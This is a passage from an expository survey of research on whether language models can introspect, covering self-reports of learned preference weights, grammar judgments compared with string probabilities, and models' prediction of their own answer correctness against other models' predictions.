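where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. The option with the higher score was the correct choice. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each decision-maker. The examples never mentioned the weights.

The researchers then used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models could only guess, and their answers correlated with the same learned weights at 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlations for the other half rose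 to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

Training on reports also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore learned more than a list of artificial weights, although another model might share many of their assumptions about what Jean Valjean would like.

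These results are strong evidence that a model can describe something it has learned only from examples. They are weaker evidence of privileged access, because the outsiders in the comparison had not seen the examples. The second clause of the test in *Looking Inward* gives the observer the target's training data. An observer with the same 50 choices would probably succeed, since it could estimate the weights by standard statistics, much as the researchers did from the models' own choices. A closer test would compare GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which trained on the same choices but learned slightly different weights. If each model's reports matched its own weights better than the other model's, the training examples could not explain the difference.

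Plunkett and colleagues state that they did not test whether the models introspect. The models may have learned to describe themselves as choosing a certain way when they learned to choose that way, without inspecting how they choose. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge.

### Why the results differ

The six studies ask different things of the model and compare it with different outsiders.

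| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Outside comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edit changes behavior in open-ended responses | Another model trained on the same examples | No self-advantage |
| *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* | How often an edit changes an answer | Another fine-tuned model | No consistent self-advantage |
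| *Strangers to Themselves* | Rates of behavior across situations | Questions about AI agents in general, and other models' answers and behavior | Difference of 0.02 in correlation |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Reasons for a yes-or-no decision | Explanation from another family, with no data on the target | Uplift of 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of a hint on a multiple-choice answer | Another model trained on the target's behavior | Self-advantage of 25.3 points |
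| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights learned from example choices | The same models without the fine-tuning | Correlations of 0.54 and 0.50, against 0.10 and −0.01 |

The observer's training affects what a result can establish, but it cannot by itself explain why the results differ. *Would this change your answer?* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are consistent with the advantage disappearing whenever the observer has learned about the target, but the other studies are not. Li and colleagues trained their observer and still found a large advantage, while the models in *Strangers to Themselves* had almost none over outsiders with no training on the target.

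The kind of behavior is a more promising explanation. In the hint task, the target's answer is a single letter, so Qwen could simulate itself to find its answer to the question without the hint. That would not work for a long response, or for a rate over hundreds of situations. *Strangers to Themselves* similarly proposes that a property of one answer is present in the computation that produces it, whereas a general tendency exists only in the model's weights and may not be represented in any single computation. Consistent with this, training on single prompts improved the models' predictions about single prompts but not about their general tendencies. The explanation is still a conjecture, and the tie in the "Are you sure?" test counts against it, because the answers there were short too. A direct test would vary the length of the behavior while keeping the models and the training the same.

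*Would this change your answer?* offers two other conjectures about its disagreement with Li and colleagues. The first is that self-advantages may be fragile. The second is that a model may have to learn the target's general habits before it can benefit from any access to itself, in which case a varied set of behaviors would need more training data than the hint task does. The second conjecture fits poorly with another result from Li and colleagues. When models learned to describe parts of Llama's hidden states, Llama's lead over Qwen was widest with little data. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama had reached 71% of its final score on one measure, and Qwen 35%. However, that task is very different from predicting behavior in conversations, so only a larger training run would settle the question.

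Written reasoning may account for some of the uplift in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but not all of it. Most of the model families in the paper reason in writing before they answer, and a model that can reread its reasoning has evidence that an outsider lacks. But the Gemma 3 models do not produce such reasoning and still had an uplift of 1.7 points. In *Strangers to Themselves*, turning reasoning on helped two of three frontier models predict their own behavior from the exact questions. It improved their predictions about AI agents in general by a similar amount, which suggests that the gain came from better analysis of the questions rather than better self-knowledge.

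Model size does not explain the disagreement over edits and hints, because both studies compared models with about 8 billion parameters. It could still matter elsewhere. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the frontier models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones, with a difference in correlation of 0.02, but the uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17 allows for a modest improvement. *Would this change your answer?* also trained a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters to predict its own behavior, but compared only the two small models with an observer.

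The null results could also arise because training changes the model's behavior, so the model learns to describe behavior it no longer has. Several experiments make this explanation unlikely. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged, and the model's predictions did not improve. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, updating the correct answers during training to match the model's current behavior made no significant difference. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests why some change may be harmless. It controlled how often the training answers agreed with the model's current behavior. When at least 70% agreed, the model's explanations matched its current behavior better than its original behavior. At 60% or less, they stopped matching either.

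The explanation with the most direct support is similarity between models. Li and colleagues took patterns in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B that become active on particular kinds of text, such as the names of cities, and trained several models to describe them. A judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own patterns, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and its instruction-tuned version 77.1, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how the target's hidden states corresponded to its own, and 74.1 when the researchers fitted that correspondence first. On this task, close relatives of the target did as well as the target. Nobody has shown that the same is true of explanations of behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* took its outside explanations only from other families, so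 the uplift it found could come from belonging to the same family rather than from being the same model.

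## Models' judgments about grammar and word prediction

A test of self-access needs an observer that closely resembles the target model, because a close relative may describe the target as well as the target describes itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) ran such a test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models about grammar and about the next word in a text, then compared the answers with the probabilities that the same models and others assigned to the text. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and received no fine-tuning for the task. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model.

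Linguists study the rules speakers follow by asking them whether sentences sound acceptable, assuming that the answers reflect the knowledge speakers use when they talk. The same method would work on language models if models could introspect about their knowledge of language. If they can't, a model's correct answer to "Is this sentence grammatical?" may reveal little about how it produces sentences.

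### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Before these experiments, researchers disagreed about how to test a model's grammar. Some asked models for judgments, as they would ask people. Others used string probability, the probability a model assigns to a piece of text. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* and found that models did worse when asked for judgments. The answers also agreed less with the probabilities as the questions moved further from next-word prediction.

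Hu and Levy concluded that wrong answers to metalinguistic prompts (questions about language) do not prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. Answering also requires understanding the question. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer questions that use the word.

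String probability has a different problem, because it depends on what a sentence means as well as on whether it is well formed. A model may assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", since people write about an unnamed man far more often than about someone called Cordelia. Hu and colleagues express this in a formula for the probability of a string s:

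P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is the message the writer wants to express, and g is 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 if not. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. If two sentences express nearly the same message, P(m) affects both about equally, and most of the remaining difference in probability comes from grammar. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair if one is grammatical and the other is not.

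The formula explains why string probability works as a test of grammaticality for pairs of sentences but not for single sentences. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, the probabilities separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, scoring at most 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

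### The direct score and the prompted score

Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore worked with pairs. One of their examples is "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" (S₁) and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" (S₂). The direct score is the difference in log probability:

direct score = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Suppose a model assigns log probabilities of −28 to S₁ and −31 to S₂ (these numbers are invented). The direct score is 3, so the model gives S₁ about 20 times the probability of S₂.

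For the prompted score, the researchers ask, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" They list the sentences as options 1 and 2, end the prompt with "My answer is", and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. A model may favor one position whatever it contains, so they ask again with the order reversed and average the two results:

prompted score = ½ × [(log P("1") − log P("2") with S₁ first) + (log P("2") − log P("1") with S₁ second)]

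If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.80 and "2" a probability of 0.20 when S₁ comes first, the first difference is log 4, or 1.39. If it gives "2" a probability of 0.60 and "1" a probability of 0.40 when S₁ comes second, the second difference is log 1.5, or 0.41. The prompted score is the average, 0.90. Both scores are positive, so both methods favor the grammatical sentence. The two scores have different scales, but the researchers can calculate how closely the scores correlate across many pairs.

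The grammar experiment used eight prompts. Five showed both sentences and asked for a choice, and three asked about one sentence at a time. Most asked which sentence was better, grammatical or acceptable, but three of the eight asked about the model's own behavior, for example "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?"

### Separating self-access from similarity

If a model can access its own probabilities, its prompted scores should correlate better with its own direct scores than with another model's. But the same pattern can arise without such access. Suppose a certain construction is unusual in one model's training text but not in another's. The first model's answers and probabilities will both reflect this, so its answers will match its own probabilities better than the other model's, even if it answers without accessing its own. Its answers would match the probabilities of a third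 model trained on the same text just as well.

Song, Hu and Mahowald measured similarity in two ways. First, they sorted the pairs of models into five categories, from most to least similar:

- a model paired with itself
- "seed variants", which are versions of one model that differ only in the random choices made during training
- the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model
- other models from the same family
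- unrelated models

Second, they calculated how closely the two models' direct scores correlated. This measure does not depend on the prompts.

They then fitted a regression, which predicts how well model A's prompted scores correlate with model B's direct scores:

predicted correlation = intercept + b × (similarity of A and B) + adjustment for the category

Pairs of a model with itself are the reference category, so their adjustment is zero. The researchers expected that if models had access to their own probabilities, these self-pairs would have a higher correlation than similarity alone would predict. For example, if similarity predicted a correlation of 0.13 and self-pairs reached 0.23, the extra 0.10 would be a same-model effect. The other categories would then have negative adjustments, because their correlations would be lower than those of self-pairs even after correcting for similarity.

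### Results on grammar

Experiment 1 used 670 pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs, and 378 pairs that earlier researchers had collected from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. All the models did better than chance by both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger models were more accurate when asked.

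Although both methods were fairly accurate, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.25. If each method picked the grammatical sentence 85% of the time, the two would agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance, because both would usually be right. A kappa of 0.25 would then correspond to agreement on about 81% of pairs.

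For the main comparison, Song, Hu and Mahowald kept the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, because pairs that nearly every model gets right leave little room for a self-advantage. On these pairs, the correlation between prompted and direct scores never exceeded 0.25, even when both scores came from the same model. The correlation was not significantly different when the scores came from two related models, and it was 0.03 lower when they came from unrelated models.

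The regression had an intercept of 0.032 and a similarity coefficient of 0.103. The table combines these with the reported adjustments. Its similarity values are invented, except for the 1.00, and the value for unrelated models was chosen to reproduce the reported difference of 0.03.

| Pair of models | Similarity | Reported adjustment | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with itself | 1.00 | 0 | 0.135 |
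| Seed variants | 0.98 | +0.004 | 0.137 |
| Base and instruction-tuned versions | 0.90 | +0.020 | 0.145 |
| Same family | 0.50 | +0.052 | 0.135 |
| Unrelated | 0.20 | +0.050 | 0.103 |

For unrelated models, the calculation is 0.032 + 0.103 × 0.20 + 0.050 = 0.103. None of the adjustments is negative, so there is no sign of a same-model effect. The adjustments for seed variants and for base and instruction-tuned versions do not differ significantly from zero. The other two are significantly positive, so less similar models did better than their similarity predicted. The same pattern appeared across all 1,048 pairs.

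### Results on word prediction

Judging grammar might require a sophisticated form of introspection, so Song, Hu and Mahowald also tested something simpler. In Experiment 2, models chose between two possible last words for a text, the original word and another of similar frequency. In two of the four sets of 1,000 items, neither word was correct.

| Set | Source of the text | Example of a choice | Similarity coefficient |
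|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Articles that were probably in the training data | "proposing" + "marriage" or "fielder" | 0.40 |
| News | Articles from late October 2024 | "olive oil as their" + "base" or "untrained" | 0.83 |
| Nonsense | News sentences with each word replaced by another of the same part of speech | "tolerant spite despite" + "stark" or "crusader" | 0.49 |
| Random words | Words drawn from a list | "polished fatalism baryta" + "inadmissible" or "savours" | 0.56 |

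The last two sets address a weakness in the first two. When one word is clearly right, a model's answers and probabilities can agree simply because both are right, and both will agree with other models' probabilities for the same reason. Models have more room to differ when there is no correct answer.

When asked about the nonsense and random items, the models chose each word about half the time, but their probabilities still showed slight preferences. They favored the original word in the nonsense set, where it at least had a suitable part of speech, and the alternative in the random set, probably because it was a more common word form on average. Models could therefore still resemble one another by responding to the same cues.

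The results again showed no same-model effect. More similar models had higher correlations in all four sets. The adjustments for models in the same family and for unrelated models were between 0.05 and 0.09, and the other two categories did not differ significantly from self-pairs.

### What the test could have detected

The comparison relies heavily on near-identical models. A model's similarity to itself is always 1, so the regression must estimate the expected correlation at that point from other pairs. If the relationship between similarity and correlation changes near 1, the estimate will be wrong. Seed variants reduce this problem because their similarity is close to 1.

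Song, Hu and Mahowald's most direct evidence against a self-advantage comes from their separate analysis of OLMo-2, the only family with seed variants, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. They describe these variants in one place as starting from different random weights and in another as seeing the same training data in a different order. Self-pairs differed from other pairs by between −0.011 and +0.008, depending on the data, and none of the differences was significant. Because this analysis did not correct for similarity and the other pairs included 7B models matched with 13B models, it should have slightly favored self-pairs.

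However, a near-identical observer also makes a real advantage hard to detect. Suppose a model does consult its own probabilities, but its answers also contain noise unrelated to any model's probabilities. The correlation with another model's direct scores is then

correlation with the other model = correlation with itself × similarity

If the correlation within the model were 0.15 and its similarity to the other model were 0.98 (an invented figure), the other model's correlation would be 0.147. The advantage would be 0.003, too small to notice among estimates that range from −0.011 to +0.008. Even a correlation of 0.90 within the model would give an advantage of only 0.018.

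A less similar observer would make the advantage larger, but the regression would attribute it to similarity. In the same example, a model with a similarity of 0.50 would reach a correlation of 0.075, half the target's. If the researchers plotted correlation against similarity, all the pairs would lie on one straight line, with the self-pairs at its end instead of above it. The regression could therefore miss a model's noisy access to its own probabilities. Roughly, self-pairs would rise above the line only if a model's answers reflected its peculiarities more strongly than the preferences it shares with other models.

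The results don't fit the simplest version of this account, in which the answers contain only the model's own probabilities and noise. The correlation would then fall to zero along with similarity, but the fitted line for unrelated models starts at about 0.08. The models probably also draw on something they share, such as general knowledge of English. That knowledge could explain the whole pattern if similar models know similar things, but so could a mixture of shared knowledge and noisy self-access.

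Song, Hu and Mahowald also tested whether the null result was limited to small models. They again found no significant sign of a same-model effect among models with at least 70 billion parameters. On the 294 grammar pairs, the adjustments for same-family and unrelated models were slightly negative (−0.021 and −0.015), as a same-model effect would predict, but neither was significant. On the Wikipedia items, both were significantly positive. The analysis makes it less likely that small model size explains the null result. It does little to address the shortage of close observers, because none of the large models had a seed variant.

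Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that theirs is a null result and that another setting, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive one. All the models they tested date from 2024. In the abstract of the September 2025 revision, they make the stronger claim that "LLMs cannot introspect". The evidence supports the more cautious statement. It counts against a large advantage in these models on these questions, but the test could have missed a small one.

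### What the questions ask about

Another objection is that a question about grammar concerns English, not the model's own probabilities. People can know that a phrase is nonstandard and still use it every day, so their judgment of the phrase would not predict their speech. Likewise, a model trained on ordinary text should expect some common mistakes. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People often make this kind of error because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb, so a model can reasonably assign the sentence some probability and also judge it ungrammatical.

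Wang and colleagues found evidence that models represent grammaticality separately from string probability. They trained probes on the hidden states of six base models, using ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On BLiMP, the probe for Gemma-2-9B picked the grammatical sentence 88% of the time, compared with 75% for string probability. For OLMo-3-7B, the improvement was only about one percentage point. The probes were worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones such as "The actor won the battle". The probes' scores on BLiMP also correlated with string probability at only 0.23 to 0.31.

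If a model answers grammar questions from this separate information, its answers could depend on its internal states and still correlate poorly with its direct scores. The experiment would then have compared the answers with the wrong internal quantity. This is only a possibility, because the probes do not show what the models use when they answer. Wang and colleagues also reported correlations across individual sentences with many different meanings, whereas Song, Hu and Mahowald measured differences within minimal pairs, which removes much of that variation.

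The three prompts about the model's own behavior partly address the objection, and the questions in Experiment 2 are closer to what the probabilities measure because they are about the next word. But the main analysis averages the correlations across prompts, which could make an advantage limited to questions about the model's own behavior hard to see. Analyzing those prompts separately would be more informative.

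The researchers also argue that the models' high accuracy shows they understood the prompts well enough that misunderstanding can't explain the whole null result. This argument is convincing for questions about English but less so for questions about what the model would produce. A model could treat "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" as asking which sentence is correct, and score well without trying to predict its own behavior.

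### The challenge to earlier evidence of self-access

Song, Hu and Mahowald found no self-advantage, and they suggest two reasons why Binder and colleagues might have found one. First, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their models to predict themselves. Second, they gave both models the same fine-tuning data but did not otherwise control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so each might predict itself better simply because the other is a poor substitute for it.

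The objection identifies a missing control but does not show that similarity caused the gap. Researchers could test this by training a seed variant of the target on the target's behavior and checking whether it predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself. The closest comparison in the original experiments was between GPT-4o and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, and GPT-4 still had a clear advantage in predicting itself. But Song, Hu and Mahowald found that models of the same family can be noticeably less alike than seed variants, so a shared developer does not guarantee a close match.

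A tie with a seed variant would also be compatible with self-simulation, because a near-identical model that simulated its own answer would usually arrive at the target's answer too. The similarity control can therefore test whether the target has an advantage over a similar model, but we could not infer from a tie how either model made its predictions.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the papers' opposing titles suggest. Binder and colleagues trained models to report a simple property of their answers, whereas Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether the judgments of models without such training tracked small differences in probability. A model could learn to predict the second letter of its answer without being able to tell which of two grammatical sentences it assigns a slightly higher probability.

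### What this means for linguists

A linguist who wants to know which sentences a model tends to produce should measure string probabilities, preferably with minimal pairs, because a model's answers can be accurate about English but poorly reflect the probabilities behind its own output. Song, Hu and Mahowald conclude that measuring probabilities and asking the model draw on different knowledge, although the low agreement between the two methods is better evidence for this than the missing same-model effect. Hu and Levy note that companies offering closed models often limit access to the probabilities.

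Asking models can still be useful. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compared prompting with measuring probabilities on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. For example, if a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is right and "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" is not. The study used 282 such pairs and 17 instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters.

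String probabilities favored the right sentence more often than chance for every model, and they were more reliable than prompts for small models. But some larger models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences. Gemma 4 31B did best, at 95.3%. Pasternak suggests that string probabilities are less accurate here because models rarely add capitals or bold type for emphasis without a reason. A model that reads both sentences in a prompt does not have to produce the emphasis itself.

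To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual emphasis with random strings of symbols, which models would be even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for string probabilities. A forced-choice prompt significantly outperformed string probability in 12 cases, up from 5.

Pasternak notes that the case against introspection in grammar judgments rests on null results, and argues that prompting would be useful even if models could not introspect in this way. A model has to interpret text as well as generate it, and may use different knowledge for each. On this view, prompts measure something like comprehension, while string probabilities measure something like production. A linguist could then use a model's judgments as evidence of how it interprets sentences, without assuming that the model has any access to its own probabilities.

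## Models' confidence in their own answers

Developers estimate how likely a model's answer to a factual question is to be right so they can decide when the model should decline to answer or pass the question to a stronger model. Many methods get this estimate from the model that answered, which makes sense if it has information about its own knowledge that other models lack. To test whether it does, researchers compare how well a model predicts whether its own answers are right with how well other models predict this. Most of these comparisons have been close to a tie, but the usual scoring method may hide a small difference.

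### The first comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question before giving one. A small classifier added to the model was trained to predict the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. The estimates responded sensibly to new information. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", a model with 52 billion parameters gave an 18% probability that it knew the answer, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

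Kadavath and colleagues recognized that such estimates might only reflect how hard a question is for any model. They therefore compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. They trained each model to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to trivia questions from TriviaQA, then compared the estimates on test questions that only one model got right. Model A's estimates averaged 46.3% on the 650 questions that only it got right and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's estimates averaged 47.7% on the questions that only it got right and 40.9% on those that only A got right.

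The estimates therefore contained some information about the particular model. But each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, and an observer might have learned as much from the same record. In a second experiment, the researchers trained both models on both records. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random question the target got right higher than a random question it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

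| Record to predict | Predictor built from A | Predictor built from B |
|---|---|---|
| A's answers | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| B's answers | 0.846 | 0.872 |

Kadavath and colleagues called these results "mixed but encouraging". Self-prediction tied with cross-prediction for model A and was ahead by 0.026 for model B. Model B may just be the better predictor, which would help it in both comparisons. Averaging the two differences cancels any general skill and leaves a self-advantage of 0.013. The researchers gave no margin of error, so an advantage this small could be due to chance.

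### Why good calibration does not show self-access

The same paper is better known for showing that large models can be well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% should be correct. A model can be well calibrated without any self-access, so calibration alone does not show that a model has self-access.

Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly. A program that gave 78% as the probability of a correct answer to every question would be almost perfectly calibrated for Llama, but it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A more useful predictor might sort the questions into easy and hard, and assign 95% to the easy ones and 40% to the hard ones because models of Llama's level answer them correctly at those rates. It would be well calibrated for any model of that level without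 access to one.

A program that gives every answer the same confidence would have an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. But a predictor that ranks questions by difficulty would score well on every model that finds the same questions hard. Ruling out this explanation for a high AUC requires comparing the model with an observer that can also judge difficulty.

### Llama and Qwen predict each other's mistakes

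Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this comparison with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models answered MMLU questions in their own words, and a judge model that had the correct answers graded them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict whether a target model's answers were right, using about 10,000 graded answers from each target for training and about 3,500 more for testing. The predictor's confidence was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the target was right. It saw the question and the target's answer in one condition, and only the question in the other.

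| Target | Predictor | Accuracy, no answer shown | AUC, no answer shown | Accuracy, answer shown | AUC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

In the no-answer condition, the predictor is given only the question and has to estimate whether the target would get it right. This condition matters because a predictor that is also given the target's answer can check it. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%, so Qwen can often work out the correct option and compare it with Llama's. That probably explains why Qwen judged Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did. The result reflects knowledge of MMLU more than knowledge of Llama, and it could conceal some self-access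 in Llama.

A predictor that always said "yes" would do about as well as the models' 77.6% and 78.2%, so the similarity of these figures is not clear evidence of a tie. The AUCs are more informative because both are far above chance. They show that the models had learned something about which questions Llama gets right, and that Llama had no advantage. With Qwen as the target, however, Qwen's AUC was 0.763 and Llama's was 0.732.

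Averaging the two directions gives a self-advantage of about 0.012, close to the figure from 2022. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B. But Xiao and colleagues report two results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, 0.719 and 0.730, so repeating a run may change the score by as much as these advantages. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The results support that conclusion if "little" includes an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02.

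The researchers also tested predictors without fine-tuning, using five models as both targets and predictors. Models did not consistently predict themselves best, and the stronger models tended to be the best predictors.

### A predictor trained on many models' records

If a model has no special advantage in predicting itself, other models' records may be as useful as its own. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, with the name of the target in each prompt. This general predictor reached an AUC of 0.867 on Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. Across all eight targets, the general predictor beat predictors trained on a single target by an average of 0.041. It also beat a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model whose answers were not in the general predictor's training data (0.876 against 0.853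 on that model's answers).

These results are good evidence that models make similar mistakes and that skill at spotting them transfers from one model to another. They are weaker evidence against self-access than they appear, because the general predictor that beat Qwen3-8B was itself a Qwen3-8B, so both predictors had whatever access that model has to itself. The general predictor had also trained on about eight times as many examples, since the researchers matched its training to that of all eight specialized predictors combined. The specialized predictors for the other targets were, by default, also built from Qwen3-8B, so their results don't show whether those targets could predict themselves.

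However one interprets the comparison, a developer who has graded answers from several models can probably get better confidence estimates by training a separate predictor than by asking the model. When the researchers asked Llama3-70B whether its answers were right, without training it to judge them, its AUC was only 0.584. The general predictor, with about a ninth as many parameters, reached 0.849 on the same model's answers.

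### A shared sense of difficulty

Xiao and colleagues trained their main predictors, but most users just ask a model how confident it is. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a preprint from the company Pareto AI, Moran and Whiting (2026) examined such answers from 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Before attempting each question, a model had to answer yes or no when asked if it could solve it. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Moran and Whiting tested whether the answers showed "individuated metacognition", which they define as a model's ability to judge what it can do on a particular question, in a way specific to that model and without trying the question first.

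They began with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many measurements. Suppose model A says yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B says yes to 50, all of them among A's 80. The models disagree on 30 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.5. Yet both could be ranking the questions from easy to hard in the same order, with A saying yes further down the list.

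Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how well two underlying rankings agree after allowing for different cutoffs. In the example, it would be 1. They calculated it for every pair of models and measured how much of the variation one shared factor could explain. On the general-knowledge questions, that factor explained about 55%. The academic and legal questions also had a strong first factor, along with a few weaker ones. The answers on mathematics and programming did not fit the method's assumptions well, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

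The variation that remains could be noise, or it could be each model's knowledge of its own strengths. To distinguish these, Moran and Whiting measured pairwise calibration, which asks whether two models that differ in confidence also differ in performance. For each question, they calculated two differences:

confidence difference = A's answer − B's answer (yes = 1, no = 0)

performance difference = A's result − B's result (right = 1, wrong = 0)

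They then calculated a rank correlation between the two differences across all questions. It is 1 if the differences always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose each model in the example gets right exactly the questions it said yes to. On 30 questions, only A is confident and only A is right, so the pairwise calibration is 1. But both models could achieve this without detailed self-knowledge, by combining the shared ranking with a rough idea of how capable they are overall.

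Suppose a model C also gets 80 questions right, but A and C each get 10 right that the other gets wrong. Neither model can use the shared ranking to identify its own 10. If their confidence still predicts which model will get each of these 20 questions right, at least one of them must have information about its particular strengths. A test for individuated metacognition should therefore compare models of similar accuracy.

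Across all pairs of models, pairwise calibration averaged 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 0.072 on MATH, a set of competition problems. These values are tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero. When Moran and Whiting limited the comparison to models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

A simulation supported the same conclusion. It kept each model's confidence paired with its correctness but shuffled these pairs across questions, so that no two models shared a ranking of question difficulty. Pairwise calibration was clearly higher in the simulation than in the real data, except, again, on MATH. Individually, the real models were as well calibrated as the simulated ones, so most of their calibration must come from something they share.

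The shared ranking also only modestly predicted what models get right. On the general-knowledge questions, the main factor in confidence and the main factor in performance correlated at 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 when questions were excluded if nearly all the models got them right or wrong, or if the models' confidence was nearly unanimous.

The study's main weakness is that a single yes-or-no answer measures confidence only coarsely. A model would answer yes whether it was 55% or 95% confident. A weak private signal would change the answer only on questions where the model's confidence was close to its cutoff for answering yes, so pairwise calibration might be too low to detect.

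Moran and Whiting addressed this in a smaller experiment. They asked each model the same question 20 times at temperature 1 and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. In six of seven cases, the average confidence of all the models better predicted whether a given model would be right than that model's own share did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUCs were 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for the model's own answers. As with the averages in *Strangers to Themselves*, this does not mean that a typical observer would predict the target model's correctness better than the target itself.

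### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, confidence predicted performance even between equally accurate models, as one would expect if models had self-access. Moran and Whiting traced this to how some of the models answered. They divided the models into those with special training in written reasoning and those without. Median pairwise calibration was 0.129 for pairs with one model of each kind, and pairs of the same kind showed no significant effect. In many of the cases behind the effect, the reasoning models had solved the problem when they were only asked whether they could, so their yes or no reflected how that attempt had gone.

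An attempt gives a model evidence about its own ability, but anyone who reads the attempt has the same evidence. For a similar reason, Binder and colleagues did not allow written reasoning in their tests. The finding therefore means that the one apparent case of individuated metacognition in the study does not qualify, at least as Moran and Whiting define it.

Their explanation for the pairs of reasoning models is less convincing. They expected no effect there because both models can solve the problem before answering. But the two models may fail on different problems, and each model's attempt should be most informative about that model. The lack of an effect could instead mean that reasoning models seldom differ on these problems, or that they seldom notice when an attempt has failed.

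### How agreement can hide a private signal

If the same questions are difficult for different models, that could explain why observers do so well, but it could also make self-access hard to detect. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that an observer can often predict whether the target will be right from its own chances of success. If Gemma is likely to answer correctly when asked who wrote *Hamlet*, Llama probably is too. Pairs of the three models in their study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

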